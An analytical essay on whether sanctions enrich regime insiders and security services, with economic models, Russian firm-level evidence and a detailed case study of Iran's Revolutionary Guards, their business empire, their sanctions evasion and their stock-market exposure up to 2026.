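# How Sanctions and Foreign Threats Strengthen Security Services and Regime Insiders

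## How sanctions can enrich the people who run a regime

Economic sanctions are restrictions that one or more states place on their dealings with another country to change its behaviour, punish it or register disapproval. They can cover trade, lending, travel, arms sales and military aid. Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2024), in *Political Economy of International Sanctions*, place sanctions between voluntary agreements and the use of force as a tool of foreign policy, since the sanctioning state withholds the benefits of exchange. Governments have used sanctions far more often since the end of the Cold War.

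Comprehensive sanctions restrict most of a country's trade or finance, as the UN embargo on Iraq did from August 1990. Targeted sanctions, which their advocates call smart sanctions, restrict named people, firms or sectors, for example by freezing a bank account, banning travel or barring Americans from making long-term loans to a particular company. In 2008 the European Commission adopted targeting as a general principle, writing that the measures should fall on those responsible for the offending policy and spare others as far as possible (quoted in Draca, Garred and colleagues, *On Target?*, 2022).

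Sanctioning governments expect both kinds of sanctions to work in roughly the same way, by taking money from the rulers and their supporters until they would lose less by giving in than by holding out. An old worry is that other people bear the loss, while two overlapping groups come out stronger. Regime insiders are the officials, officers and business owners whose income depends on their closeness to the rulers. The security services are the military, the intelligence agencies, the political police and the armed organisations of a ruling party. The best-known case is the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's second military, which also owns a large network of companies. A similar worry is that threats of attack or sabotage may lead a frightened government to hand more decisions to its officers.

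Insiders become stronger in absolute terms if they have more money or power than they would have had without the pressure. They become stronger in relative terms if they hold a larger share of the country's money or power, even if they have less than before.

### Where the profit comes from

Sanctions can enrich the people who run a regime most directly by creating scarcity. An embargo seldom closes a border completely, and the goods that still get through sell for more than they cost to bring in. A scarcity rent is income earned by controlling access to goods, currency or routes that sanctions have made scarce.

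Suppose a good costs 10 abroad. Before sanctions, anyone can import it, and competition keeps the price at home close to 10. Under sanctions, only 60 units get in, and buyers bid the price up to 25. Smuggling costs 8 a unit in bribes, false papers and detours, so whoever controls the route earns 25 − 10 − 8 = 7 a unit, or 420 in total. This profit depends on keeping rivals off the road or out of the port, because competing smugglers would undercut one another until most of the margin was gone. An armed service with its own border posts can keep rivals out more easily than a merchant can.

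Now suppose the sanctioning states enforce the embargo more strictly. Only 50 units enter, the price rises to 28, and smuggling costs 14 a unit. The smuggler's margin falls to 4 a unit and total profit falls to 200, less than half what it was. Shoppers pay more even though the smuggler earns less, so a high black-market price is poor evidence that someone is getting rich.

Real embargoes can cut supply at least this sharply. After February 2022, Western countries banned exports that had made up 36% of the value of Russia's imports. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) found that Russia's imports of the banned products from the countries that banned them fell by 62%.

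The number of states imposing sanctions partly determines who collects the rent. Kaempfer and Lowenberg (2000) compare two cases in *Alternatives to Comprehensive Sanctions*. When the United States alone restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union, farmers in Canada, Australia and Argentina sold to the Soviets legally at higher prices and took much of the gain. If nearly every country refused to sell computers to Iraq, only illegal trade would remain, and Iraqi merchants would probably handle much of it. A wider coalition therefore does more damage but leaves more of the rent inside the target country.

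Sanctions also remove competitors. Foreign firms leave because their own governments order them out or because the business is no longer profitable, local private firms lose suppliers and credit, and someone else takes over their customers. Gutmann and colleagues describe a government that controls an industry protected by sanctions from foreign competition. If the public also rallies to its leaders against the outside threat, that government could gain both wealth and popularity. When foreign companies leave, political pressure on the government may also ease, because their lobbying stops. Kaempfer and Lowenberg point out that foreign firms in apartheid South Africa paid black workers more and actively promoted them, and that firms that fear for their investments often lobby the local government to change course.

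A state under sanctions still needs fuel, spare parts and weapons, and a way to pay for them. *Breaking Bad* (Lynch, 2025) lists the usual methods: rerouting trade through third countries, smuggling, and disguising payments behind shell companies and exchange houses. This work requires secrecy, contacts abroad and some immunity from customs officers, so it suits an intelligence service better than a trade ministry, which mostly lacks them. The government comes to depend on the people who can do the work, and has to tolerate them keeping some of the proceeds. Lynch expects rulers to capture more of the rents where few people hold power. In North Korea a single body, Bureau 39, oversees the illicit finance, while in Russia a wide circle of oligarchs and officials competes for it.

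Finally, a government under sanctions can claim legal powers that it would struggle to justify in ordinary times. FREE Policy Briefs' *Russia's Counter Sanctions* (2025) lists the powers Russia has used since February 2022, including the nationalisation of foreign assets, price controls, limits on moving capital, export bans and state-directed subsidies. Each gives officials something to hand out, such as a seized company or an exemption from an export ban, and nothing obliges the government to give up these powers when the sanctions end.

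### A larger share of a smaller economy

Suppose a security agency controls the invented smuggling route. Before sanctions, it earned 500 from its businesses, and everyone else in the country earned 1,500. Under sanctions, those businesses have collapsed and the agency earns 420, all from the route, while everyone else's income has dropped to 900. The agency is 80 poorer, but its share of the country's income has risen from 25% (500 of 2,000) to about 32% (420 of 1,320).

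The agency therefore gains in relative terms but loses in absolute terms. It would gain in absolute terms only if it would have expected to earn less than 420 without sanctions. Under the tighter enforcement it earns only 200. If everyone else still has 900, its share drops to 18%, so it loses in both relative and absolute terms. It would keep its original quarter of the economy only if everyone else's income fell to 600.

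Insiders behave differently depending on whether sanctions have made them richer or only richer relative to their rivals. An agency that has grown richer has a financial motive to keep the sanctions in place and to wreck any deal that would lift them. An agency that has merely lost less than its domestic rivals would be richer if the sanctions ended. It might still fear that outcome, because its rivals would recover too and could finance more opposition. In *Targeting Autocrats*, Oechslin (2013) builds a model on that fear to explain why sanctioned regimes so often adopt policies that make the damage worse. In the model, the autocrat deliberately cuts public services, which lowers the productivity of private business and leaves potential challengers with fewer resources.

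### Interest groups and the price of loyalty

Most of the theory comes from public choice, the branch of economics that treats policy as the outcome of self-interested groups competing for influence. *The Theory of International Economic Sanctions* (Kaempfer and Lowenberg 1988) applied it to the country under sanctions. In its account, supporters of a policy such as apartheid put political effort into getting more of it, and opponents put effort into getting less. Sanctions make the supporters poorer, so they demand less of the policy, as they would of any normal good. If the policy needs imported equipment, sanctions also make it more expensive. But sanctions make the opponents poorer too, and if their capacity to resist falls by more than the supporters' demand, the policy ends up more secure than before.

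It follows that total damage says little about political effect, and that what counts is whose income falls. Kaempfer and Lowenberg give a homely example. White South Africans spent three times as large a share of their income on cigarettes as black South Africans did, so an embargo on tobacco would have hurt the supporters of apartheid more than its victims. Sanctioning governments have seldom chosen their measures this way. Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1989), in *Sanctioning South Africa*, examined the restrictions that Western countries and Japan adopted in 1986 and found that seven of the nine product categories were imports from South Africa. Steel and textiles were among them, both industries with strong protectionist lobbies in the sanctioning countries. (Coal and uranium, they concede, fit that explanation badly.)

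*International Economic Sanctions Against a Dictator* (Kaempfer, Lowenberg and Mertens, 2004) adapts the argument to dictatorships, where politics works differently, using the economist Ronald Wintrobe's model. In that model, a ruler produces power from loyalty, which is bought with contracts, jobs and favours, and repression, which costs money for police, courts and prisons. Each has a price, and the ruler chooses the cheapest mix that yields the desired amount of power.

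An earlier working paper by one of the three, Mertens (2000), in *Economic Sanctions in a Dictatorship Model*, goes through the steps. Let *s* be the severity of sanctions, *E* the performance of the economy and *q* the strength of the opposition. Harsher sanctions then change the price of repression, P_R, as follows:

dP_R/ds = (∂P_R/∂E)(∂E/∂s) + (∂P_R/∂q)(∂q/∂s) + ∂P_R/∂s

The term with *E* is negative because sanctions impoverish people, who then have little to spend on resistance and so are cheaper to police. The term with *q* is positive if sanctions help the opposition to organise, and zero if they do not. The last term is positive if the embargo covers the equipment the police use.

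Sanctions have an uncertain effect on how much a ruler must spend to keep the public loyal. Hardship embitters people and raises the amount, while resentment of the foreigners may lower it. The effect is clearer among people close to the ruler, whose loyalty the ruler needs most. If the ruler decides who shares in the smuggling profits, their loyalty becomes easier to buy, because those who want a share have a new reason to stay loyal and the ruler has new money to pay them with.

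A ruler could create the same scarcity by banning imports and giving the licences to friends, but Mertens argues that the public would then blame the ruler, who would also have to pay to enforce the ban. Under sanctions, foreigners take the blame and bear much of the expense.

The regime's opponents may capture the rents instead of the ruler. A movement based in a border town, for example, can smuggle goods across the border more easily than an equally large movement in the capital. Mertens cites the black resistance in Rhodesia, the Solidarity trade union in Poland and the anti-Communists in Nicaragua as groups that benefited greatly from sanctions on their governments.

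A bigger weakness is that Mertens assumes, rather than shows, that the ruler's new rents exceed the revenue lost as the economy shrinks, on the ground that autocracies rarely rely much on income tax. That assumption looks doubtful for a state that lives on oil exports which the embargo blocks, and it fails in Mertens's own account of Haiti. After the coup of 1991, the military rulers controlled the ports, goods poured in from the Dominican Republic, and the smuggling profits paid for more repression. In 1993 the UN added an oil and arms embargo and tightened enforcement. Rents fell for everyone, and the junta signed an agreement to let the elected president return, though it broke the agreement after the UN lifted the sanctions too early. The fall in rents resembles the drop from 420 to 200 in the invented example.

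In *An institutional theory of sanctions onset and success*, Lektzian and Souva (2007) argue that sanctions increase rents and that nondemocratic leaders benefit from these rents more than democratic ones. They add that nondemocratic leaders depend on smaller coalitions, so their core supporters suffer less. Those supporters may still be worse off than they were before the sanctions.

### When the state can pass the cost on

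*Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution* (Davis 2019) shows that targeted sanctions may not avoid much of this, even though they hit insiders directly. In the model, an elite and a non-elite group have equal incomes, and the ruler values both groups' incomes but gives the elite's a weight α greater than 1. Targeted sanctions take money only from the elite. The ruler then taxes the other group to compensate the elite, who receive a fraction θ of each unit of tax, while the rest is lost in the transfer.

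In an invented example, each group starts with an income of 100, α is 2, and sanctions take 30 from the elite. If θ is 1, transfers waste nothing, and before the sanctions the ruler has already shifted incomes to about 133 for the elite and 67 for everyone else. After the sanctions, the ruler raises the tax on everyone else, and incomes settle at about 113 and 57. The elite has lost 20 of the 30, and everyone else has lost the other 10, although the sanctions didn't target them. If θ is only 0.2, taxing one group to pay the other wastes too much to be worth doing, so the elite bears the full 30.

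Davis also assumes that broad sanctions destroy more income than targeted ones for the same cost to the sanctioning state. If transfers lose no income, the broad embargo is therefore more effective. An embargo that destroyed 40 would leave the elite with 107 instead of 113. If transfers lose more income, targeted sanctions can be more effective.

Even when transfers cost nothing, the elite in this example loses money and its share of income stays at two-thirds, as before the sanctions, because the transfers only spread the loss around. For the elite to gain income or a larger share of it, there must also be a scarcity rent or a ruler who pays the elite back more than the sanctions took.

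Davis uses North Korea as an example of a state that could not pass the cost of sanctions on to the public. Sanctions from November 2016 hit the coal, iron ore, seafood and textile exports that supported the elite. Many ordinary North Koreans earned their living in informal markets, where the state could not tax them further, and the sanctions most hurt the 20 to 30% of the population on the state payroll. In talks with the United States, North Korean officials repeatedly asked it to lift the sanctions imposed since 2016. The evidence is mostly press reporting, so the case illustrates the model more than it tests it.

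### What would count as evidence

There is better data on Russia after its annexation of Crimea in 2014. Nigmatulina (2023), in *Sanctions and Misallocation*, followed about 600,000 Russian firms from 2012 to 2020 and compared those under US sanctions with others in the same industry. After sanctions, the targeted firms gained 38% more capital than the others. They also received more credit and government contracts, and the state-owned ones received more subsidies. Nigmatulina concludes that state protection more than made up for the sanctions. Keerati, in *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*, found that sanctioned firms shrank by 29% less than unsanctioned ones, but attributes more of the effect to banks. Large companies that could no longer borrow abroad turned to Russian lenders, which preferred them to smaller customers because lending to them was less risky. Nigmatulina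 doubts that market forces explain the banks' preference, since the state dominates Russian banking.

Whichever study is right, both measure a relative gain, because they compare sanctioned firms with other Russian firms. The comparison would show an absolute gain only if the sanctions had not harmed the other firms. By Keerati's account, the sanctions did harm them, because the sanctioned companies crowded them out of the credit market.

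Proving that insiders gained in absolute terms requires an estimate of what they would have earned without sanctions. An investigator might project their earlier income forward, allowing for oil prices and other changes, or compare them with similar bodies in a country that was not sanctioned. Draca and colleagues instead track how the share prices of listed companies owned by Iran's rulers respond to news of progress towards lifting sanctions. Prices should fall on such news if the owners profit from sanctions, and rise if sanctions hurt them. This method cannot measure profits from smuggling routes, which have no share price.

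In their framework, β is the elite's share of the total income that sanctions destroy, from 0 if the elite loses nothing to 1 if it bears the whole loss. An absolute gain would require a negative β, which that range excludes. A relative gain requires only that β be smaller than the elite's ordinary share of income. The invented agency started with 25% of the country's income and bore 80 of the 680 lost, a β of about 0.12.

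These figures describe institutions, and an agency's accounts can show a loss while the officers who run its border posts grow rich. Neither the agency's accounts nor its officers' wealth shows how much authority it has. Evidence of that includes who appoints the managers of seized companies and whether a civilian minister can still refuse an officer's request.

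## How Iran's Revolutionary Guards built their business holdings

The Revolutionary Guards went into business with a civilian president's approval, long before the heaviest sanctions. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the leader of the 1979 revolution, created the force that year to defend the new Islamic Republic, partly against a possible coup by the regular army. According to the Iranian news site IranWire, the charter that parliament approved in 1982 allowed the Guards to do relief and construction work in peacetime if the government asked and they stayed ready to fight.

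When the war with Iraq ended in 1988, Iran needed rebuilding, and the Guards had engineers, heavy machinery and many men who would soon be idle. In 1989 Ali Khamenei, the new Supreme Leader (the cleric who outranks the president and commands the armed forces), ordered the creation of Khatam al-Anbiya, an engineering company that became the government's biggest contractor. President Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani backed the plan and gave the engineers roads to build. In 2013 he said, "This was beneficial both to the country and to the Guards."

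Rafsanjani also had political reasons. *Beyond the IRGC* (Valadbaygi, 2025) describes a pact in which he brought in the Guards as allies against left-wing Islamists who opposed his market reforms. An article of the constitution encouraged the regular army to help with reconstruction, and the government read it as covering the Guards too. *The wartime economic takeover of the Iranian state* (Jalilvand, 2026) adds that Rafsanjani hoped business would keep the commanders out of politics and stop them from wrecking his attempts at reconciliation with the West.

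The Guards needed raw materials and machinery to build dams and pipelines, so they began importing both. To finance the work, they also imported consumer goods and built their own ports, all without telling the government.

The bonyads, nominally charitable foundations, were also part of Rafsanjani's pact. After the revolution, courts confiscated the property of the royal family and the old elite, and much of it went to foundations that answered only to the Supreme Leader. By the mid-1980s one of them, the Mostazafan Foundation, owned 203 mining and manufacturing businesses, 472 farms, 101 construction firms and nearly 2,800 properties. The bonyads are separate from the Guards, but the Supreme Leader appoints the heads of both, and Valadbaygi treats them as a single "military-bonyad complex". Mohammad Khatami, the reformist who succeeded Rafsanjani in 1997, listed more than 1,000 bonyad companies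 for sale. The Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists that can veto laws, blocked the plan, and the Mostazafan Foundation gave up only a handful of its roughly 400 firms.

Sanctions contributed little to any of this. The United States banned American trade with and investment in Iran in 1995, but other countries' companies kept doing business there. Total of France signed a contract in 1997 to develop part of South Pars, the huge gas field that Iran shares with Qatar.

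### Privatisation under Ahmadinejad

The Guards' holdings grew fastest after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a former commander, became president in 2005. Two-thirds of his first cabinet came from the military and security forces. Iran's constitution reserved most large industries for the state, but Khamenei had approved a looser reading in 2004, and in 2006 he decreed that private companies and "public, non-governmental" bodies could own up to 80% of the shares in banking, energy, transport and telecommunications companies. The government counted the Guards' investment funds and the bonyads as non-governmental, so it could sell state companies to the Guards and classify the sales as privatisations.

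The Guards' cooperative foundation controlled an investment group, Etemad Mobin, that moved into telecommunications. Their credit institution, Ansar, grew into a national bank with more than 600 branches and about six million customers. Bazoobandi writes in *Iran's Revolutionary Guards* (2019) that the Guards pushed genuine private investors aside by getting round the privatisation rules, with Khamenei's support.

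The UN Security Council began to sanction Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, so the sanctions overlapped with the share transfers. Valadbaygi thinks sanctions gave the government a pretext, since it could present each transfer as "economic resistance". That is plausible, but Khamenei had approved the new reading of the constitution two years before the first UN sanctions, and a friendly president might well have handed over the shares without that pretext.

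### When foreign companies left

Sanctions made a more obvious difference in gas. Shell and Total withdrew, and the government gave Khatam al-Anbiya's subsidiaries contracts to develop phases of South Pars without asking anyone else to bid. As a road builder, Khatam al-Anbiya would have struggled to win that work against Shell. But it was already large by then. Valadbaygi cites reports that it controlled more than 800 registered companies as early as 2010, two years before the harshest oil and banking sanctions.

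The Guards could also remove foreign competitors without help from sanctions. In 2004, a few hours after Tehran's new international airport opened, they parked vehicles on the runways and shut down the computers. A Turkish-Austrian consortium, TAV, had won the contract to run the airport, and the Guards called this a security risk. TAV had to withdraw, and Guards affiliates got the work without a new tender.

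A later energy contract described by Bazoobandi shows a subtler method. In 2016, after the nuclear agreement had lifted most international sanctions, SK Group of South Korea and Unit International of Turkey won a $3 billion contract with the energy ministry to build five power plants. MAPNA, an experienced Iranian company that Bazoobandi counts as a Guards affiliate, got no share. The state inspectorate then investigated whether the tender had been fair, and the ministry had to shrink the project so that domestic firms could compete for later phases. Shortly afterwards, Unit signed a $7 billion oil and gas extraction contract with Zarubezhneft, a Russian state company, and Ghadir, which Bazoobandi also links to the Guards. The ministry could go ahead with the power plants only after that deal was signed.

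Formally, the two deals were separate. Bazoobandi infers a bargain from the order of events and from the accounts of people who had worked for Guards companies or their competitors. They said that commanders often used unfinished projects as bargaining chips. If the inference is right, the Guards used their influence over officials to take a share of the business that came back when sanctions eased.

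### How a covert oil sale works

In 2012 the United States and the European Union tightened sanctions on Iran's oil and shut Iranian banks out of SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. Iran could still pump oil, but it had to hide where the oil came from and find a way to be paid.

A covert oil sale typically begins with an old tanker owned by a shell company. After loading, the crew switches off the ship's transponder or broadcasts a false position. The crew then pumps the oil into a second ship at sea, often off Malaysia, whose papers list another country of origin. A trading company registered in a place like Dubai or Hong Kong sells the cargo to a small Chinese refinery, which pays in yuan so that the money doesn't have to pass through an American bank. Other front companies spend the yuan on goods that Iran wants, or an exchange house pays out the equivalent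 in another currency.

The buyer wants a discount for the risk. The National (2026) put it at more than $10 a barrel before the 2026 war. Suppose the world price is $70 and the refinery pays $60. The shipowner charges $4, the trading company keeps $4, and forged papers and currency exchange take another $2, leaving $50 for the Iranian state. (Apart from the discount, these numbers are invented.) On a million barrels a day, the trading company would collect nearly $1.5 billion a year, and a Guards network that also owned the ship would collect more. But the refinery's $10 discount is the largest share, so much of the profit from evading sanctions ends up in China.

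The Guards can also take their share as crude, because the government pays its armed forces partly in oil. Roger Macmillan, a security analyst quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *IRGC downplays Pezeshkian claim of 20 m. oil barrels*, says the state prices this oil at about 600,000 rials to the euro, while the market rate is 1.14 million. A barrel worth €50 would then count as 30 million rials of military funding, but the €50 would fetch 57 million rials at the market rate. He adds that the Guards have their own oil headquarters alongside the national oil company, with shadow companies and sales networks that reach as far as China.

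The front companies need managers whom nobody would connect with the Guards. Bazoobandi describes young Iranians, mostly men from poor families, who make quick money by hiding the real owners. Some hold second passports and some have changed their names. The Guards do not require them to be devout, and many like luxury.

According to IranWire, some private companies work for the Guards without knowing it and are added to the American sanctions list when investigators trace the connection. In March 2019 the US Treasury listed 25 people and companies in a network that it accused of moving more than a billion dollars through Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. After such discoveries the Emirates shut down private Iranian exchange houses, so even a failed evasion scheme can hurt the Guards' private competitors.

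Imports offer a similar profit. The Guards protect Iran's borders, so they control many of the posts and docks where customs officers might look for smuggled goods. Ahmadinejad, whose presidency had done much to enrich the Guards, sarcastically called them "smuggler brothers" in 2011. In *Trump's Sanctions Have Solidified the IRGC's Economic Empire*, Ghaffari cites a member of parliament's 2007 estimate that their smuggling brought in $12 billion a year, but warns that statistics on the subject are unreliable.

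### Rouhani's attempt to push them back

Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 promising to restore relations with the West and to reduce the Guards' role in business. He said Ahmadinejad's privatisations had moved assets from "an unarmed government" to "a government with arms". The 2015 nuclear agreement gave Rouhani the chance to offer contracts to other bidders. In 2016, for example, the government opened parts of Khatam al-Anbiya's multibillion-dollar high-speed railway project to private Iranian companies.

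Ghaffari thinks the policy was beginning to work when Donald Trump left the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Hardliners could then say that Rouhani had been a fool to trust Washington. When the United States designated the Guards a terrorist organisation in April 2019, members of parliament, including reformists, wore Guards uniforms in solidarity. In a poll that September, 63% of Iranians said the Guards should take part in construction and other economic work.

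Valadbaygi disagrees, writing that Rouhani failed to curb the Guards even while sanctions were lifted. According to IranWire, Rouhani eventually asked them to take on large projects that private companies could not finance. The United States left the agreement little more than two years after sanctions relief began, which was probably too soon to settle the disagreement. Ghaffari worked for the National Iranian American Council, which campaigned against Trump's sanctions. Ghaffari's evidence includes a 4% rise in deposits at Ansar Bank after new sanctions in 2019, but this is weak evidence because prices in Iran were rising much faster, so the deposits had probably lost value.

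In *Iranian Guards' business empire to win big if U.S. sanctions lifted*, Hafezi and McDowall (2026) quote a senior Iranian source who said that the renewed sanctions left less room for evasion and made the illicit networks more expensive to run. Bazoobandi likewise found that the Guards' sanctions-busting abroad had declined since 2018. The Guards may still have strengthened their position relative to Iran's private companies, which had no ports or intelligence service to rely on.

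### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei and began a new war. According to Hafezi and McDowall, the Guards helped install Khamenei's son Mojtaba as Supreme Leader and came out of the fighting with more power inside Iran. Macmillan says President Masoud Pezeshkian tried to appoint his own choice of intelligence minister but was blocked.

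In the first weeks of the war, Iran made the Strait of Hormuz too dangerous for most other shipping, which kept the oil of rival Gulf producers off the market. The National reported that Iran earned about $9 billion from crude in 40 days, more per day than before the war, and that its crude sold at a premium of $2 to $3 a barrel instead of the usual discount. On 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports. Exports fell from almost 1.9 million barrels a day in March to 209,000 by May, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Blockade Has Cost Tehran $6bn in Oil Revenue*.

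Writing in early June, Jalilvand expected the Guards to profit anyway. Bombing had caused several hundred billion dollars in damage, and Khatam al-Anbiya was the obvious company to repair it. Other firms might do much of the work as subcontractors, while the Guards' companies kept most of the profit. The blockade also pushed trade onto land routes and disguised ships, which the Guards understood better than anyone. In May, Iran had set up a Persian Gulf Strait Authority to charge ships for passing through Hormuz. Jalilvand calls it largely an administrative front for the Guards, who can enforce the fees with their missiles and boats.

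Jalilvand concludes from this that the Guards, who once depended on the state for contracts and favours, now collect money that the state relies on in important ways. Taxes and spending cuts had not made up for lost oil revenue, and much of the remaining oil money came through channels that the Guards controlled.

The blockade has since cut off most of that oil money. The United States reinstated it on 14 July, after a pause around an interim deal in June. In September Ghaddar, Tunagur and Harvey reported for Reuters that no Iranian crude had got through the strait to China since then. Even in 2019 and 2020, under the harshest American sanctions of the time, some oil had left every month. Iran could still sell oil already at sea beyond the blockade, but that stock had shrunk from about 90 million barrels to 29 million, and Ynet reported that payments for it might largely stop by mid-December.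 On 3 December International Business Times' *Trump's 'Ironclad' Blockade Has Cost Iran Over $33 Billion, U.S. Says* (2026) put exports at close to zero; the $33 billion in its title is the US military's own figure.

The Guards' skill at evading sanctions with false papers and shell companies was valuable while Washington relied on banks and lawyers to enforce them. Much of that value disappeared when Washington sent warships to turn tankers back. The Guards may still be earning well from goods that come in by land, but no figures on that trade are available. Khatam al-Anbiya can profit from rebuilding only if somebody pays for it, and lost oil exports make that harder for the state, because oil normally covers about a third of its budget.

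In June Xinhua's *Iran receiving up to 2 mln USD on average from each ship* (2026) reported a claim by an Iranian member of parliament that Iran was collecting fees of $1.5 million to $2 million per ship, partly in cryptocurrency and goods. At that rate, it would take 112 to 150 paying ships a day to match the $225 million a day that oil brought in early in the war, and that is roughly all of the strait's peacetime traffic.

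Forecasts of annual income from Hormuz fees differ widely. *Hormuz transit fee could add a new cost to global oil trade* (Dayanand) gives $6.8 billion for a fee run jointly with Oman, while *Iran's 7% Hormuz toll could mint $100+ billion a year* (Hilotin) gives about $136 billion. A 7% fee would raise that much only if cargo worth $1.9 trillion passed each year. At $100 a barrel, the 20 million barrels a day that passed before the war would be worth about $730 billion a year. In late August a parliamentary committee approved an article on fees for ships from "authorised" countries, but the full parliament had yet to vote, according to *Can Iran Toll the Strait of Hormuz?* (Czuleger, 2026).

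It is also unclear who gets the money. Fars, a news agency linked to the Guards, said the fees would go to the treasury under a scheme involving the finance ministry. Jalilvand only presumes that the Guards control the revenue. The government was still supporting the Guards in June, when Pezeshkian said it had given their Aerospace Force 20 million barrels of oil for the war, about 11 days of exports at the early spring rate. A Guards spokesman claimed to know nothing about it.

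Jalilvand's claim is therefore best read as describing how Iran sold its oil up to the spring of 2026. By December the state had hardly any oil revenue left to depend on. Jalilvand may still be right about the balance of power, because the president cannot choose his own intelligence minister and so is unlikely to take back the ports.

### How much of the economy?

Journalists often write that the Guards control about a third of Iran's economy, usually without showing a calculation. Other estimates exceed half. Valadbaygi puts the figure at more than 50% of GDP in 2013, but for the whole military-bonyad complex, which includes the foundations, the regular army and the police. Ma (2026), in *Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard controls a sprawling business empire*, repeats the number but describes it as the share of "IRGC-affiliated foundations".

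Bazoobandi also puts the Guards' share at half, but by a stranger method. The calculation starts from an International Monetary Fund publication, which found that the informal economy in developing countries equalled 35% to 44% of official GDP in the 1990s. It then assumes that the Guards' share has not fallen since. But the publication covered unregistered business of every kind, such as street trading and undeclared wages, and did not measure the Guards' share.

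The Guards' share of Iran's economy is hard to estimate because they publish no accounts and hide many of their companies behind other people's names. Even with full accounts, researchers would have to decide what to count. If Khatam al-Anbiya wins a contract for 100 and pays private subcontractors 70, it controls a project worth 100 but adds at most 30 to GDP. An estimate that compares the turnover of the Guards' companies with GDP would make that contribution look more than three times as large as it is. Bank deposits and minority shareholdings raise similar problems. Jalilvand, who thinks the Guards dominate the economy, declines to give a percentage.

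### What sanctions added

Armies in other countries have built business empires without facing an embargo like Iran's. Pakistan's Fauji Foundation, set up in 1954 to look after former soldiers, owns fertiliser and cement companies, and Pakistani army engineers have built major roads since the 1960s. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1990 and imposed further sanctions after its nuclear tests in 1998, but the country kept its access to world trade and banking. Egypt's army has run farms, factories and construction companies for decades while receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. Like the Guards, both armies have cheap labour, tax privileges and a government reluctant to refuse an armed force.

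The Guards did not need sanctions to become a large business, but sanctions probably changed what kind of business they became. Iranian politics alone can explain the roads, the dams and the telecommunications shares. The no-bid contracts at South Pars are much harder to explain that way, and without sanctions the covert oil trade would have had no reason to exist. Nobody has worked out how much smaller the Guards' holdings would be without those contracts and the oil trade, and it is hard to see how anyone could with no accounts to start from.

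The rise of Guards officers may also have helped cause the sanctions. Valadbaygi argues that Ahmadinejad's government deliberately undermined better relations with the West by taking a hard line on the nuclear programme, which brought on the sanctions of 2006 to 2010. That government included many former Guards officers and was already transferring state companies to the Guards. If Valadbaygi is right, anyone who simply compares the Guards' holdings before and after the sanctions will attribute to them growth that was already under way.

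## Whether the Guards lose from sanctions and gain from their removal

The Guards publish no accounts, so researchers have had to judge the effect of sanctions on them from other figures. The two most useful are the share prices of companies the Guards partly own and the size of Iran's military budget. Both suggest that the sanctions in force from 2012 to 2015 cost the Guards money, but neither covers smuggling, where the Guards would be most likely to profit from sanctions.

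### Finding the Guards on the stock exchange

Before using share prices, Draca and colleagues had to identify the companies the Guards owned. They relied on the reasons that the United States, the European Union and the UN publish when they freeze a company's assets. For many Iranian companies, the stated reason was that the Guards owned or controlled them. The search also covered Setad, a conglomerate that Ali Khamenei ran as Supreme Leader and that gave him an income outside parliament's control.

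Only six of the 75 companies and other bodies named in the documents traded on the Tehran Stock Exchange. Shareholder records showed 44 more listed companies in which at least one of the 75 held shares. Together, the six companies and the stakes in the other 44 were worth about $12.2 billion, a tenth of the market.

Good news lifts most shares, so the researchers also needed companies with no tie to the Guards or Setad for comparison. They excluded 144 companies that the 75 owned only through intermediaries and another 28 that Reuters or an American think tank had linked to either owner, which left 88. They also excluded companies that supplied the nuclear programme, because a nuclear deal would change their business whatever happened to sanctions.

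### The Geneva weekend

In November 2013 Iran and six world powers reached an interim agreement in Geneva, the first big step towards the nuclear deal of 2015. The timing was convenient for research because important news came out while Iran's stock exchange was closed. The last round of talks began on a Wednesday evening, after the exchange had closed for the weekend, and encouraging reports came out over the next two days. Trading resumed on Saturday, 23 November. Negotiators announced the agreement early on Sunday, a few hours before the market reopened.

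Draca and colleagues compared those two trading days with the 60 before them:

R_it = α_i + φ·Geneva_t + θ·(Owned_i × Geneva_t) + u_it

Here R_it is the percentage change in company *i*'s share price on day *t*, α_i is that company's usual daily change, and u_it is the remaining unexplained change. Geneva_t equals 1 on the two days and 0 otherwise. Owned_i equals 1 for companies connected to the Guards or Setad and 0 for others. So φ is the extra daily rise for unconnected companies, and φ + θ is the extra daily rise for connected ones. If the connected companies had been profiting from sanctions, φ + θ should have been negative.

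The result was strongly positive. Shares in unconnected companies rose by 0.65 percentage points a day more than usual, while shares in connected companies rose by 1.9 points a day more than usual, or 3.8 over the two days. That added about $465 million to the value of the Guards' and Setad's holdings. Based on how Iranian shares normally moved with the oil price, oil would have had to rise by about $45 a barrel to lift shares as much as those of connected companies rose in one day. The largest daily move in the oil price during the period was about $8.

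The researchers repeated the calculation for 388 two-day periods between April 2012 and July 2015, and none produced a wider gap between connected and unconnected companies. But the connected companies had done worse than the others on several days in the weeks before Geneva, so part of their rise may have been a recovery from an unrelated dip. On the other hand, the estimate may be too low. On the last trading day before the event, the six companies named in the sanctions documents rose about two points more than the unconnected ones, perhaps because someone with inside knowledge was already buying.

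### Three years of negotiating news

Because results from a single weekend can be misleading, Draca and colleagues also used two databases to count news articles about the negotiations for every trading day from April 2012 to July 2015. Both groups of shares rose on days with heavy coverage, and shares in the connected companies rose about twice as much. The talks clearly moved forward on seven days according to one database and eight according to the other. The two owners' holdings gained a total of $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion on those days.

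Progress in the talks also made an air strike on Iran less likely, which alone might have lifted the shares. To test this, the researchers compared Iranian share prices in 2012 with the odds of a strike on Intrade, a betting website. Shares fell when a strike looked more likely, but those of connected companies did not reliably fall further than the rest. The lower risk of a strike might therefore explain some of the general rise, but it does not easily explain the gap between connected companies and the others.

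Targeted sanctions may have made Setad's companies more sensitive to news about the negotiations. Before the US Treasury sanctioned 37 firms in Setad's network in June 2013, the share prices of its listed holdings responded to such news no more than those of unconnected companies. Afterwards they responded more. American officials later told Reuters that they had picked Setad to push Khamenei towards a deal, and the Geneva agreement came five months after the sanctions. But Iranians also elected Rouhani in June 2013, so the timing is weak evidence of the sanctions' effect.

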